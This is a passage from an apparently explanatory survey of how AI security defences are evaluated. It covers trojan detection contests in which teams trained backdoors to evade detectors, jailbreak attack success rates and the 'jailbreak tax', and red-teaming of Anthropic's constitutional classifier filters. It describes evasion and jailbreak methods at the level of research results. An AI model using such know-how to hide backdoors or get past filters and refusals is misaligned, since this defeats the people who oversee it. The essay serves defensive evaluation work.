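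When the attack also targeted the second detector, its ASR against PAD-SMA under the conservative rule rose from 3.32% to 94.56%. With at most ten changes to an app's features, such as the permissions it requests, the ASR was 36.34%. Against the undefended network, the same attack's ASR was 94.75% with that limit and 100% without it. PAD-SMA therefore lowered the ASR by 58 points with the limit and 5 points without it. Part of each reduction may come from flagging more apps of every kind, since PAD-SMA flags 10.43% of benign apps and the undefended network flags 3.13%.

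## Models with hidden triggers and the tools that look for them

A trojaned model is one that someone has tampered with before it reaches its user. It behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square added to an image, and then gives the output the attacker chose. Attackers usually insert a trojan by adding the trigger to some of the training examples and labelling them with the chosen output.

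Whereas the detectors discussed so far examine one picture, text or file at a time, a trojan detector examines a whole model, usually without seeing the trigger. Its true positive rate is therefore the share of trojaned models it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of trojan-free models it flags. To measure these rates, researchers have to train many models of both kinds, which takes a lot of computing time. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) estimate that training one fairly simple image model takes 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

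Test sets are therefore often small. One round of TrojAI's tests had 48 models. If half of them were trojan-free, a single false alarm would change the FPR by about 4 percentage points, so the round would be too small to check a claimed FPR of 1%.

### Three comparisons for an evasive trojan

Some attackers design trojans to be hard to detect. A study of such a trojan needs three baselines because the trojan could fail in three ways.

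Researchers need to compare a trojaned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs with that of trojan-free models trained for the same task. This rules out a trojan that damages the model enough for its user to notice in routine testing. Accuracy may also be related to how easy the trojan is to find. In TrojAI's February 2023 round, for models that locate objects in images, detectors judged 90% of the less precise models correctly and 79% of the more precise ones. In the August 2022 round, they did better on the more precise models, judging 87% correctly compared with 79% of the less precise ones. Researchers therefore can't assume which way a difference in accuracy will shift a detector's score.

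Trigger success is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. The baseline is the trigger success of a standard trojan, made with no attempt to evade detection. Comparing the two rules out the possibility that a trojan is hard to find only because it hardly works. Reese and colleagues tested this possibility by running existing detectors on weaker trojans. For models that answer questions about a text, the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. For language models, four detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the original trojans, but their scores on the weaker ones varied widely, and the worst did little better than chance. The language-model test included only 12 models with weaker trojans, but it shows that weakening a trojan can be enough to make it harder to detect.

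A trojan-free model also has a trigger success rate above zero. If the researchers add the trigger to every test image, a model that ignores it will still give the attacker's label to images that belong to that class. With ten equally common classes, that is about 10% of the test images.

Researchers need to compare a detector's score on evasive trojans with its score on standard trojans. Otherwise, a low score on evasive trojans might only mean that the detector can't find either kind. If they used a different detector for each kind, they could not tell whether the score fell because of the evasion or the change of detector.

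### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that used these comparisons. In its track for evasive trojans, each team received trojan-free networks that classify MNIST digits. Each team also received 200 specifications, each giving a trigger and the label it should cause, and trained 200 trojaned networks to match them. The triggers had to work more than 97% of the time, so a team could not win by submitting weak trojans.

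The organisers' server ran three detectors on the submitted networks and on trojan-free networks that the teams had never seen. One detector relied on a network's accuracy, and another on its specificity, which is how well it ignores patterns other than the real trigger. The third, MNTD, learns to recognise trojaned networks from their outputs on a set of chosen inputs. The server trained MNTD on part of each team's submission and tested it on the rest, so the training data included examples of that team's trojans. A team's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score won, so a team had to evade all three detectors.

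Teams could also learn from their earlier scores. CodaLab hosted this track, and its page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), lists a practice phase of about three months with five submissions a day. For the final ranking, each team had five submissions in total, and the organisers used a new set of trojan-free networks. A team that had tuned its trojans to resemble the practice set would not necessarily do well on the new one.

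The organisers provided a set of standard trojans and their own evasive method as baselines. The evasive method keeps trojaned networks similar to trojan-free ones.

| Trojaned networks | Highest AUROC | Fall from standard trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 0.941 | |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 0.739 | 0.202 |
| Third place | 0.542 | 0.399 |
| Second place | 0.526 | 0.415 |
| First place | 0.493 | 0.448 |

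The winning entry lowered the score by 0.448 compared with standard trojans, to the level of chance. This difference measures the whole effect of designing a trojan for evasion. The entry lowered the score by 0.246 compared with the organisers' evasive trojans, which measures its improvement on an existing method.

The order of the top three may be luck. With 200 networks of each kind, a detector that guesses at random will often score 0.03 above or below 0.5, so none of the three scores is clearly different from chance.

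The scoring rule also rewarded teams for pushing the AUROC of the accuracy and specificity detectors below 0.5, a flaw that Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. An AUROC well below 0.5 is not a sign of good hiding, because reversing the detector's decisions turns a score of 0.2 into 0.8.

The three detectors scored at most 0.493 against the winner, so each would score at least 0.507 if its predictions were reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning entries still beat the baseline trojans after correcting for this. If the correction leaves the two baselines unchanged, the winner's corrected score is between 0.507 and 0.739, which is 0.202 to 0.434 below the score for standard trojans. MNTD did fall to chance, which surprised Mazeika and colleagues because it had trained on the submitted trojans.

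In the competition's final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new MNIST networks, half of them with trojans made by the second-placed team's method, and asked teams to build detectors for them. MNTD and two other well-known detectors scored between 0.490 and 0.603, but the two best new detectors scored 1.00. How well a trojan evades detection therefore depends on how hard the defender tries, just as the result of an attack on a detector depends on how hard the attacker tries.

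One of those new detectors examined the networks' parameters rather than their outputs. Mazeika and colleagues take the success of such methods as a sign that inserting a trojan without leaving a detectable trace in the parameters may be hard. The trace could also come from how the trojaned networks were trained rather than from the trojan itself, so trojan-free networks trained the same way would be a useful extra baseline. The competition also supplied labelled examples for training detectors, whereas a company checking a downloaded model may have no examples of any trojan it contains.

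### A floor effect on CIFAR-10

*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues, 2022) trains a trojaned model and a detector against each other. The detector takes a model's outputs on random images and estimates the probability that they came from a trojan-free model. It learns to tell trojaned and trojan-free models apart, while the trojaned model learns to evade it without reducing its own accuracy or its trigger's success rate.

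For any output *z*, the best possible detector gives the probability

p_free(*z*) / [p_free(*z*) + p_trojan(*z*)]

where p_free(*z*) and p_trojan(*z*) measure how likely each kind of model is to produce that output. Sahabandu and colleagues prove that, at the solution of this contest, the two are equal for every output. The detector then always answers 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach this solution in practice, so they also tested it on three image sets. The third, EuroSAT, contains satellite images of land.

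| Image set | Accuracy, trojan-free | Accuracy, evasive trojan | Trigger success, evasive trojan | Standard trojan evades detector | Evasive trojan evades detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.12% | 95.36% | 95.30% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.10% | 69.35% | 94.90% | yes | 100% |
| EuroSAT | 86.09% | 86.46% | 97.13% | 0% | 100% |

On MNIST, the detector always caught the standard trojan and never caught the evasive one, so the evasion made a difference of 100 points. On CIFAR-10, the evasive trojan also escaped every time, but the detector could not tell the standard trojan from a trojan-free model either. Detection was already as low as it could go, so the test could not show a further fall, which statisticians call a floor effect. The evasive trojan may be much better hidden than the standard one on CIFAR-10, or no better at all, and this test can't show which. A reader who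 saw only the last column would think that the method had worked equally well on all three image sets.

Sahabandu and colleagues suggest that a detector trained against the evasive trojan may be poorly suited to finding the standard one. A detector that can find standard trojans on CIFAR-10 would score high enough on them for a drop on evasive trojans to be visible. Such detectors probably exist, since one team in the Trojan Detection Challenge did very well on CIFAR-10 networks using simple statistics of their parameters, although those networks and trojans were different.

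On MNIST, the evasive model misclassified 4.64% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.88% for the trojan-free model, so a user who tested it on ordinary digits might reject it without a trojan detector. EuroSAT provides the best evidence for the method. The model with the evasive trojan was more accurate on ordinary images than the one with the standard trojan (86.46% compared with 83.69%), its trigger worked slightly more often (97.13% compared with 95.17%), and only the standard trojan was caught.

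The 100% evasion rates also depend on the detector's threshold, since even random guessing would catch 5% of the trojans at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Scores from different rounds of TrojAI

The TrojAI programme ran 24 rounds of detection tests between 2020 and 2024. In each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built a set of models with and without trojans. It released some of them for teams to develop detectors and kept the others secret for testing. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors and language models.

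Reese and colleagues give average scores for most rounds, but only for detectors that reached a minimum AUROC and met limits on other measures. The minimum was normally 0.85, but they lowered it in some rounds where few or no detectors qualified.

| Round | Type of model | Minimum AUROC | Detectors included | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.85 | 14 | 0.905 |
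| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.85 | 96 | 0.924 |
| August 2023 | Agents in a simulated world | 0.85 | 19 | 0.989 |
| March 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.75 | 3 | 0.814 |
| August 2024 | Windows malware detectors | 0.70 | 5 | 0.721 |
| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | | 0 | all below 0.6 |

These averages make performance look more even than it was, because the average can't fall below 0.85 in a round where that is the minimum score. In the February 2023 round, ten detectors reached the usual minimum and averaged 0.898. Reese and colleagues then lowered the minimum to 0.70 to include five more, which brought the average down to 0.844. The number of detectors that qualified, and whether the minimum had to be lowered, are better signs of how hard a round was.

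Even two rounds with the same minimum and the same type of model are hard to compare. Between February 2021 and September 2022, the average for image classifiers rose by 0.019. Both the detectors and the models had changed in that time. If S(detectors, models) is the average score, the rise splits in two:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] + [S(old, new) − S(old, old)]

The first bracket is the improvement in the detectors, and the second is the effect of changing the models. Calculating either requires S(old, new), the score of the old detectors on the new models. Reese and colleagues tried to measure it, but the old detectors they tried could not load the newer models because PyTorch, the library used to build the models, had changed between the rounds. The rise of 0.019 could mean that detectors barely improved, or equally that they improved by 0.150 while the new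 models made the task harder by 0.131.

The mix of models matters enough to make this a problem. In the September 2022 round, detectors judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes correctly and 87% of those with more. A round with a larger share of models with few classes would therefore have a lower average even if the detectors stayed the same. Teams also tended to get fewer example models for developing their detectors in later rounds, sometimes only one with a trojan and one without.

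Like-for-like comparisons had been possible earlier. Reese and colleagues took detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran them on the models from all three rounds. One team's December detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the other two. Another team's February detectors did well on the February and August models, and reasonably well on the December ones. Because every detector was run on the same three sets of models, easier models can't explain that difference.

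Running the new detectors on the old models would give S(new, old), which is another way to separate the two effects. The answer might differ, because the new detectors could have improved more on one set of models than on the other. To keep the original comparison possible, the organisers of a long-running test would have to store each detector with the software versions it needs and save new models in a format those versions can load.

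## Jailbreaks measured by success rate and by the quality of the answers

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or a setting that gets the model to comply anyway. The defence is part of the model, so nobody can remove it as they could remove a detector from an image classifier. The undefended baseline would be a version of the same model without refusal training, which developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders use.

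Researchers who only want to know how often a jailbreak works don't need an undefended version of the model, because they can compare the jailbreak with sending the same model the unmodified request. To measure the quality of the jailbroken answers, they need to know how well the model would have answered if it had never learned to refuse.

### What a success rate estimates

For jailbreaks, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of harmful requests that get at least one successful response, however many attempts each one takes.

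*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and compares it with the result of a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Enrolling more patients makes both estimates more precise. But if the doctors had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, enrolling more patients would not make the comparison fair.

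They set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two underlying probabilities to be worth comparing. The two-year and three-year survival rates don't meet this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its probability accurately. A rate fails this condition if the requests aren't really harmful, or if the judge (the person or program that decides whether a response is a success) makes too many mistakes.

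### One attempt and the best of many

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, then

P(at least one success in *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a 2% chance per attempt, 50 attempts succeed about 64% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison that didn't account for the number of attempts. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an older attack. Their attack left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks words. It collected 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older attack got one response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% success rate, so the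 58-point gap doesn't show which attack is better.

To see how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the test on the same 100 requests, from the MaliciousInstruct dataset, and collected 49 responses per request at every setting. One setting, temperature, makes the choice of words more random as it increases. With one attempt per request, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted the best of 49 attempts, the ASR rose with temperature.

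An invented example shows how the two results fit together:

| Setting | Chance per attempt, 20 easy requests | Chance per attempt, 80 hard requests | ASR, one attempt | ASR, best of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less random | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| More random | 92% | 2% | 20% | 70% |

The extra randomness makes success slightly less likely on the easy requests and slightly more likely on the hard ones, so the average success rate stays the same. But a request with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same kind of shift in the real data.

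An attack that gets many attempts has to be compared with the unmodified request given the same number of attempts. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts each, but their baseline was a single response to each unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%, and the best jailbreak reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, and 83% of them succeeded at least once.

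| Baseline | Baseline ASR | Effect of the best jailbreak (88%) | Effect of a jailbreak with an ASR of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request, one attempt | 31% | +57 points | +29 points |
| Unmodified request, 50 attempts | 83% | +5 points | −23 points |

Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model, so they did worse than asking again. The comparison is imperfect, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge and set the temperature to 2.0, which makes outputs far more random than in normal use. The jailbreaks might also have done better at that temperature.

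A mismatch in the number of responses per request can also favour the baseline. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests. According to their strictest judge on this model, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 30%, while sending each unmodified request 100 times gave 50%. But no jailbreak got more than 25 responses per request, so this doesn't show that repetition works better.

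No unmodified request succeeded when sent only once. This is compatible with the 50% success rate after 100 attempts. If every request had the same chance of success, that rate would mean about 0.7% per attempt, and a test with one attempt on each of 50 requests would have no successes 71% of the time.

One solution is to report the ASR at several fixed numbers of attempts, as He, Wen and colleagues (2026) do in *Fair ASR*. They compared TAP, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request and tries again. Best-of-N is close to a repeated-attempts baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 attempts and trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. On GPT-4o it was still ahead after 100, by 85.0% to 54.5%, so elaborate attacks can beat mere repetition on some models. (Equal attempts don't mean equal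 cost, since TAP also has to run the second model.)

### What the judge counts

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, a model that refuses every time will have an ASR of 63% after 100 attempts.

The simplest judges search for refusal phrases and count any response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with two others on the same attacks. One jailbreak translated requests into languages with little training data and translated the responses back. These are the results for the model Vicuna 7B:

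| Judge | ASR, unmodified | ASR, translated | Effect of the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 30% | 100% | +70 points |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 4% | 80% | +76 points |
| Language model with detailed scoring rules | 24% | 6% | −18 points |

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker either. The third judge is therefore probably the most accurate here, although nobody had checked its accuracy on this task. The jailbreak also got four responses per request while the baseline got one, so translation would probably look even worse by that judge's scores if both got the same number.

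A judge's errors can also create a difference between two equally safe models. For a single attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

Here the judge is the detector, and successful jailbreaks are what it should flag. In their example, jailbreaks succeed half the time on both models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. A TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model would produce this, with 76% and 16% on the second. A researcher who knows these rates can undo the error:

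true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models. The correction needs separate error rates for each model, and for each jailbreak if some produce responses that are harder to judge.

Flawed requests can also distort the results. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten requests about political activities, from Chu and colleagues' set of 160, with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. Such requests raise the ASR measured without an attack, even though answering them isn't a failure of refusal training.

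### The jailbreak tax

A model may comply and still give a poor answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes two ways to measure answer quality separately from willingness to answer. The first applies jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without refusal training. Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, so any change in its scores reflects a change in ability. The second adds jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at making other models comply tended to reduce the tested model's ability.

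Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, so that they could test real jailbreaks on them. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from the WMDP dataset, 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and some harder problems. For the Llama 3.1 models, they either added an instruction to refuse the topic or trained the model to refuse it. The baseline is the same model before this step, which is the undefended version that is usually missing.

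The researchers couldn't do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, so they relied on its existing refusals. They reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, and the model refused 92.8% of them. For the baseline, they reworded the problems again to be about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects, because strange wording alone might cause mistakes.

The jailbreak tax is the share of baseline accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

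tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / baseline accuracy

Refusals don't count as jailbroken answers, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that the attacker gets. It varied widely by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Countering the refusal instruction, or retraining the model to answer | Little or none |
| Filling the prompt with examples of compliance | Little |
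| Translating the request | Over 40% on the hardest mathematics |
| Having another model rewrite the request | Over 40% (TAP) and over 80% (PAIR) on the hardest mathematics; up to 92% overall |

PAIR, a simpler relative of TAP, cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K by 91%, from a baseline of 93.9% to about 8% among jailbroken answers. Because rewriting a prompt can damage the question in it, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in some tests to change only the text around the question.

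Across attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, while jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

Two tests suggest that the jailbreak, not the refusal training, caused the loss of accuracy. After the training, accuracy barely changed on subjects that the models hadn't been taught to refuse. Countering the refusal instruction was also enough to restore full accuracy, so the models still had the knowledge.

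A low tax doesn't make a jailbreak productive. The number of correct answers an attacker gets, as a share of what the unrefusing model would give, is

ASR × (1 − tax)

if the ASR counts every non-refusal. Filling the prompt with examples had almost no tax, but it worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions for Llama 3.1 70B. An attack that always got an answer and had a tax of 50% would yield more than twice as many correct ones.

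One weakness of the tax is that, like a percentage fall in AUROC, its scale starts at zero accuracy, although guessing would get 25% on the biology questions. Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline of 79.2% on those questions, so its tax would be only 68% if its jailbroken answers were no better than guesses. A tax of 60% is therefore close to a total loss on the biology questions, but not on the mathematics questions.

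The other weakness is that the baseline covers all questions, while the jailbroken accuracy covers only those the model answered. Suppose a model that never refuses gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, for 70% overall. If a jailbreak works only on the easy questions and the model gets 80% of them right, the tax is −14%, as if the jailbreak had improved the model. The correct baseline is the 90% accuracy on easy questions, which gives a tax of 11%. The mismatch matters little when a jailbreak nearly always gets an answer.

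### Newer models

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model as for the smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with harmless science questions. The models would answer these anyway, so the baseline was the same model without a jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking for both the jailbroken model and the baseline and kept the best score for each, so the jailbreaks got no more attempts than the baseline.

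The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and the average with one:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 25.5 points | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.1 points |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 27.1 points | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.1 points |
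| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 15.2 points | 71.9% → 67.4% | 4.5 points |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 16.2 points | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0 points |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 17.9 points | 97.0% → 73.2% | 23.8 points |

CloningScenarios accounts for two thirds of the total loss for Opus 4.6. The stronger model lost more points on this test than the weaker one because it started from a higher score. Even so, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 was more accurate on it than Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak. The tax measures how much accuracy the attack removes, but the accuracy that remains matters more for assessing misuse.

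The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because they used different attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the request in a code, and stronger models are better at decoding. None uses another model to rewrite the request, the method that reduced performance most in Nikolić and colleagues' tests. The average also gives every jailbreak equal weight, whereas an attacker can choose a good one. One attack, which its developers had optimised to evade separate filters, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

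Results may differ on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tested nine jailbreaks on a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.6, which lacks the usual refusals, working as a research agent on biology tasks. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score with one. They call this result preliminary. They had told the agent to keep working in code, but it did so only part of the time, and a skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better.

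Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. That seems right for question-answering, since Opus 4.6 lost little on four of the five tests. They assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, and they tested only Anthropic's models.

### When any compliance is a failure

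A developer may have reason to ignore the quality of the answer. Some material, such as abuse aimed at a real person, does harm without being accurate. A company may also have promised that its model will never help with certain requests, and even an incompetent answer breaks that promise. In these cases the success rate is the right measure, even if the tax is 90%.

The judge must then count any real attempt to comply as a success, whether or not the answer is useful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out more generally that different judges define success differently. Even the loosest definition shouldn't count a response that only translates the request as a success.

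If the developer only wants to know whether a failure is possible, one example is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of attacks as an "existence proof", which needs no success rate or baseline. To find out how often users could cause a failure, the developer should allow as many attempts as a real user would make. The 50% that Nguyen and colleagues measured after 100 unmodified requests, without a jailbreak, would then be a finding about the model's safety.

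When an attacker seeks dangerous knowledge, both the quality of the answer and what the attacker could have learned elsewhere matter. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have worked just as well. If it would, even a jailbreak that doesn't make the model's answers worse gives the attacker little that they couldn't have found anyway.

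## Filters that guard language models

A filter is a program separate from the chat model, unlike refusal training, which is built into the model. It reads the user's prompts, the model's answers or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The developer can get an undefended baseline by running the same model with the filter off, and a baseline for the filter by counting how often it blocks harmless conversations.

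Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One checks the prompt, and the other rescores the answer as the model generates it and can stop generation partway. Both filters are language models trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

### Points and ratios

Sharma and colleagues measured attack success on two sets of prompts. The first set was synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, which Anthropic says numbered 10,000. The second was a random sample of prompts written by human red-teamers who had been offered money to attack an early version of the filters.

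| Prompts | Model used as the baseline | ASR, no filter | ASR, filter | Fall in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | With refusal training | 86% | 4.4% | 81.6 | 20 |
| Red-team | With refusal training | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 | 28 |
| Red-team | Without refusal training | 16% | 0.5% | 15.5 | 32 |

The filters cut the attack success rate by six times as many percentage points in the synthetic test as in the red-team test, but by a larger factor in the red-team test. The drop in points can't exceed the baseline, so even a perfect filter could cut the red-team test's 14% baseline by only 14 points. The ratio better reflects the attacker's effort. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 1.2 synthetic prompts per success without the filters and 23 with them. For red-team prompts, the numbers would be 7 and 200.

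A ratio becomes unreliable when few attacks succeed. Suppose the 0.5% came from 5 successes in 1,000 prompts. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.16% to 1.2%. The fall in the success rate would be between 12.8 and 13.8 percentage points, but the ratio could be anything from 12 to 86.

The baselines in the two tests aren't equivalent either. The red-teamers wrote their prompts to get past the filters, and many changed the meaning of the question in the process, which is probably why the prompts succeeded only 16% of the time on a model with no safeguards. Someone attacking an unfiltered model would have no reason to write such prompts and would probably do much better than 14%. For the synthetic test, Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that failed on a model without refusal training, so the success rate on that model would be close to 100%.

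The tests also counted success differently. A synthetic prompt succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answers and met some other conditions. For a red-team prompt to succeed, the answer had to earn at least half of an unrestricted model's score.

For the red-team prompts, Sharma and colleagues also tested the prompt filter alone, which cut the attack success rate from 14% to 2%. Adding the answer filter cut it to 0.5%. The answer filter stopped three quarters of the attacks that still succeeded against the prompt filter, although it accounted for only 1.5 of the 13.5 percentage points of total reduction when added second. If they had added it first, it might have accounted for most of the reduction.

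### Two filters with very different costs

The red-team test used prototype filters that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking 44% of prompts at random would have reduced the attack success rate from 14% to 7.8%, so the prototype was much better than chance. However, few people would use a service that refused so often.

The improved filters in the synthetic test were far less disruptive for users. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with the unfiltered model, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

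Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 or more hours attacking the prototype with the 44% refusal rate, and none of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. They never attacked the filters that produced the 0.38-point increase, so the two results do not describe the same system.

### The successor and its several baselines

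*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four systems, including an "exchange" filter that reads the answer together with its prompt and a two-stage system that sends only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. The production system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

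| System | Added compute (previous generation = 100) | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 |
| Exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.050% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The rate is 32% lower than the one Cunningham and colleagues measured on their rebuilt version of the previous generation, and 39% higher than the two-stage system's 0.036%. The abstract that the ICLR conference lists for *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the two-stage system as the production system and gives the 0.036% rate.

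The saving in compute also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange filter, which used the most compute of the four. The reduction is 29-fold relative to the previous generation. Both ratios cover only the filter's compute. If that falls from 23.7% of the model's own compute to about 1%, Anthropic's figure, the total compute for running the filtered model falls by about 18%.

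An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the score of a model without safeguards. The production system's rate of serious vulnerabilities per query is 73% below the previous generation's, but that figure is based on a single vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, the production system's 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for the newer designs is stronger when combined, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. Red-teamers also received sample questions and higher rewards for the last two systems, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find.

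No unfiltered model went through the same red-teaming, so these rates can be used to compare filters with one another but not to calculate how much a filter lowers the rate compared with having none. The red-teaming also missed some attacks. With considerable effort, experts outside the reward programme found jailbreaks for the two-stage system that worked on all the target questions.

Attacks that get past a filter may damage the answer, the loss called the jailbreak tax earlier. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation, using harmless science questions from GPQA Diamond. The baseline was the same model, Claude Opus 4, without an attack:

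| | Accuracy | Loss in points | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% | | |
| First attack | 32.3% | 41.9 | 56% |
| Second attack | 49% | 25.2 | 34% |

The questions have four options, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The vulnerability counts already exclude the worst answers, because an answer must reach half of an unrestricted model's score to count. It would therefore be wrong to reduce those counts by another 56% or 34% to allow for the loss of accuracy.

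### Whether a false-positive budget holds

A false-positive budget is the share of harmless prompts that a developer is willing to let the filter flag. A score threshold that meets the budget on one set of harmless prompts will meet it after deployment only if real users' harmless prompts score similarly.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals and a simpler one that measures perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. The detectors guarded four small chat models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, against twelve families of published jailbreaks. The researchers set each detector's threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured false alarms on harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

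A detector called MTK had a false positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% budget. Even with only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

MTK failed this test because of its reference data. It compares each prompt with 1,600 stored prompts, and some of the harmless ones came from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, and a threshold set on them was too low for prompts from other sources.

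Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds again using ToxicChat. These are some of the results, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector and model | FPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
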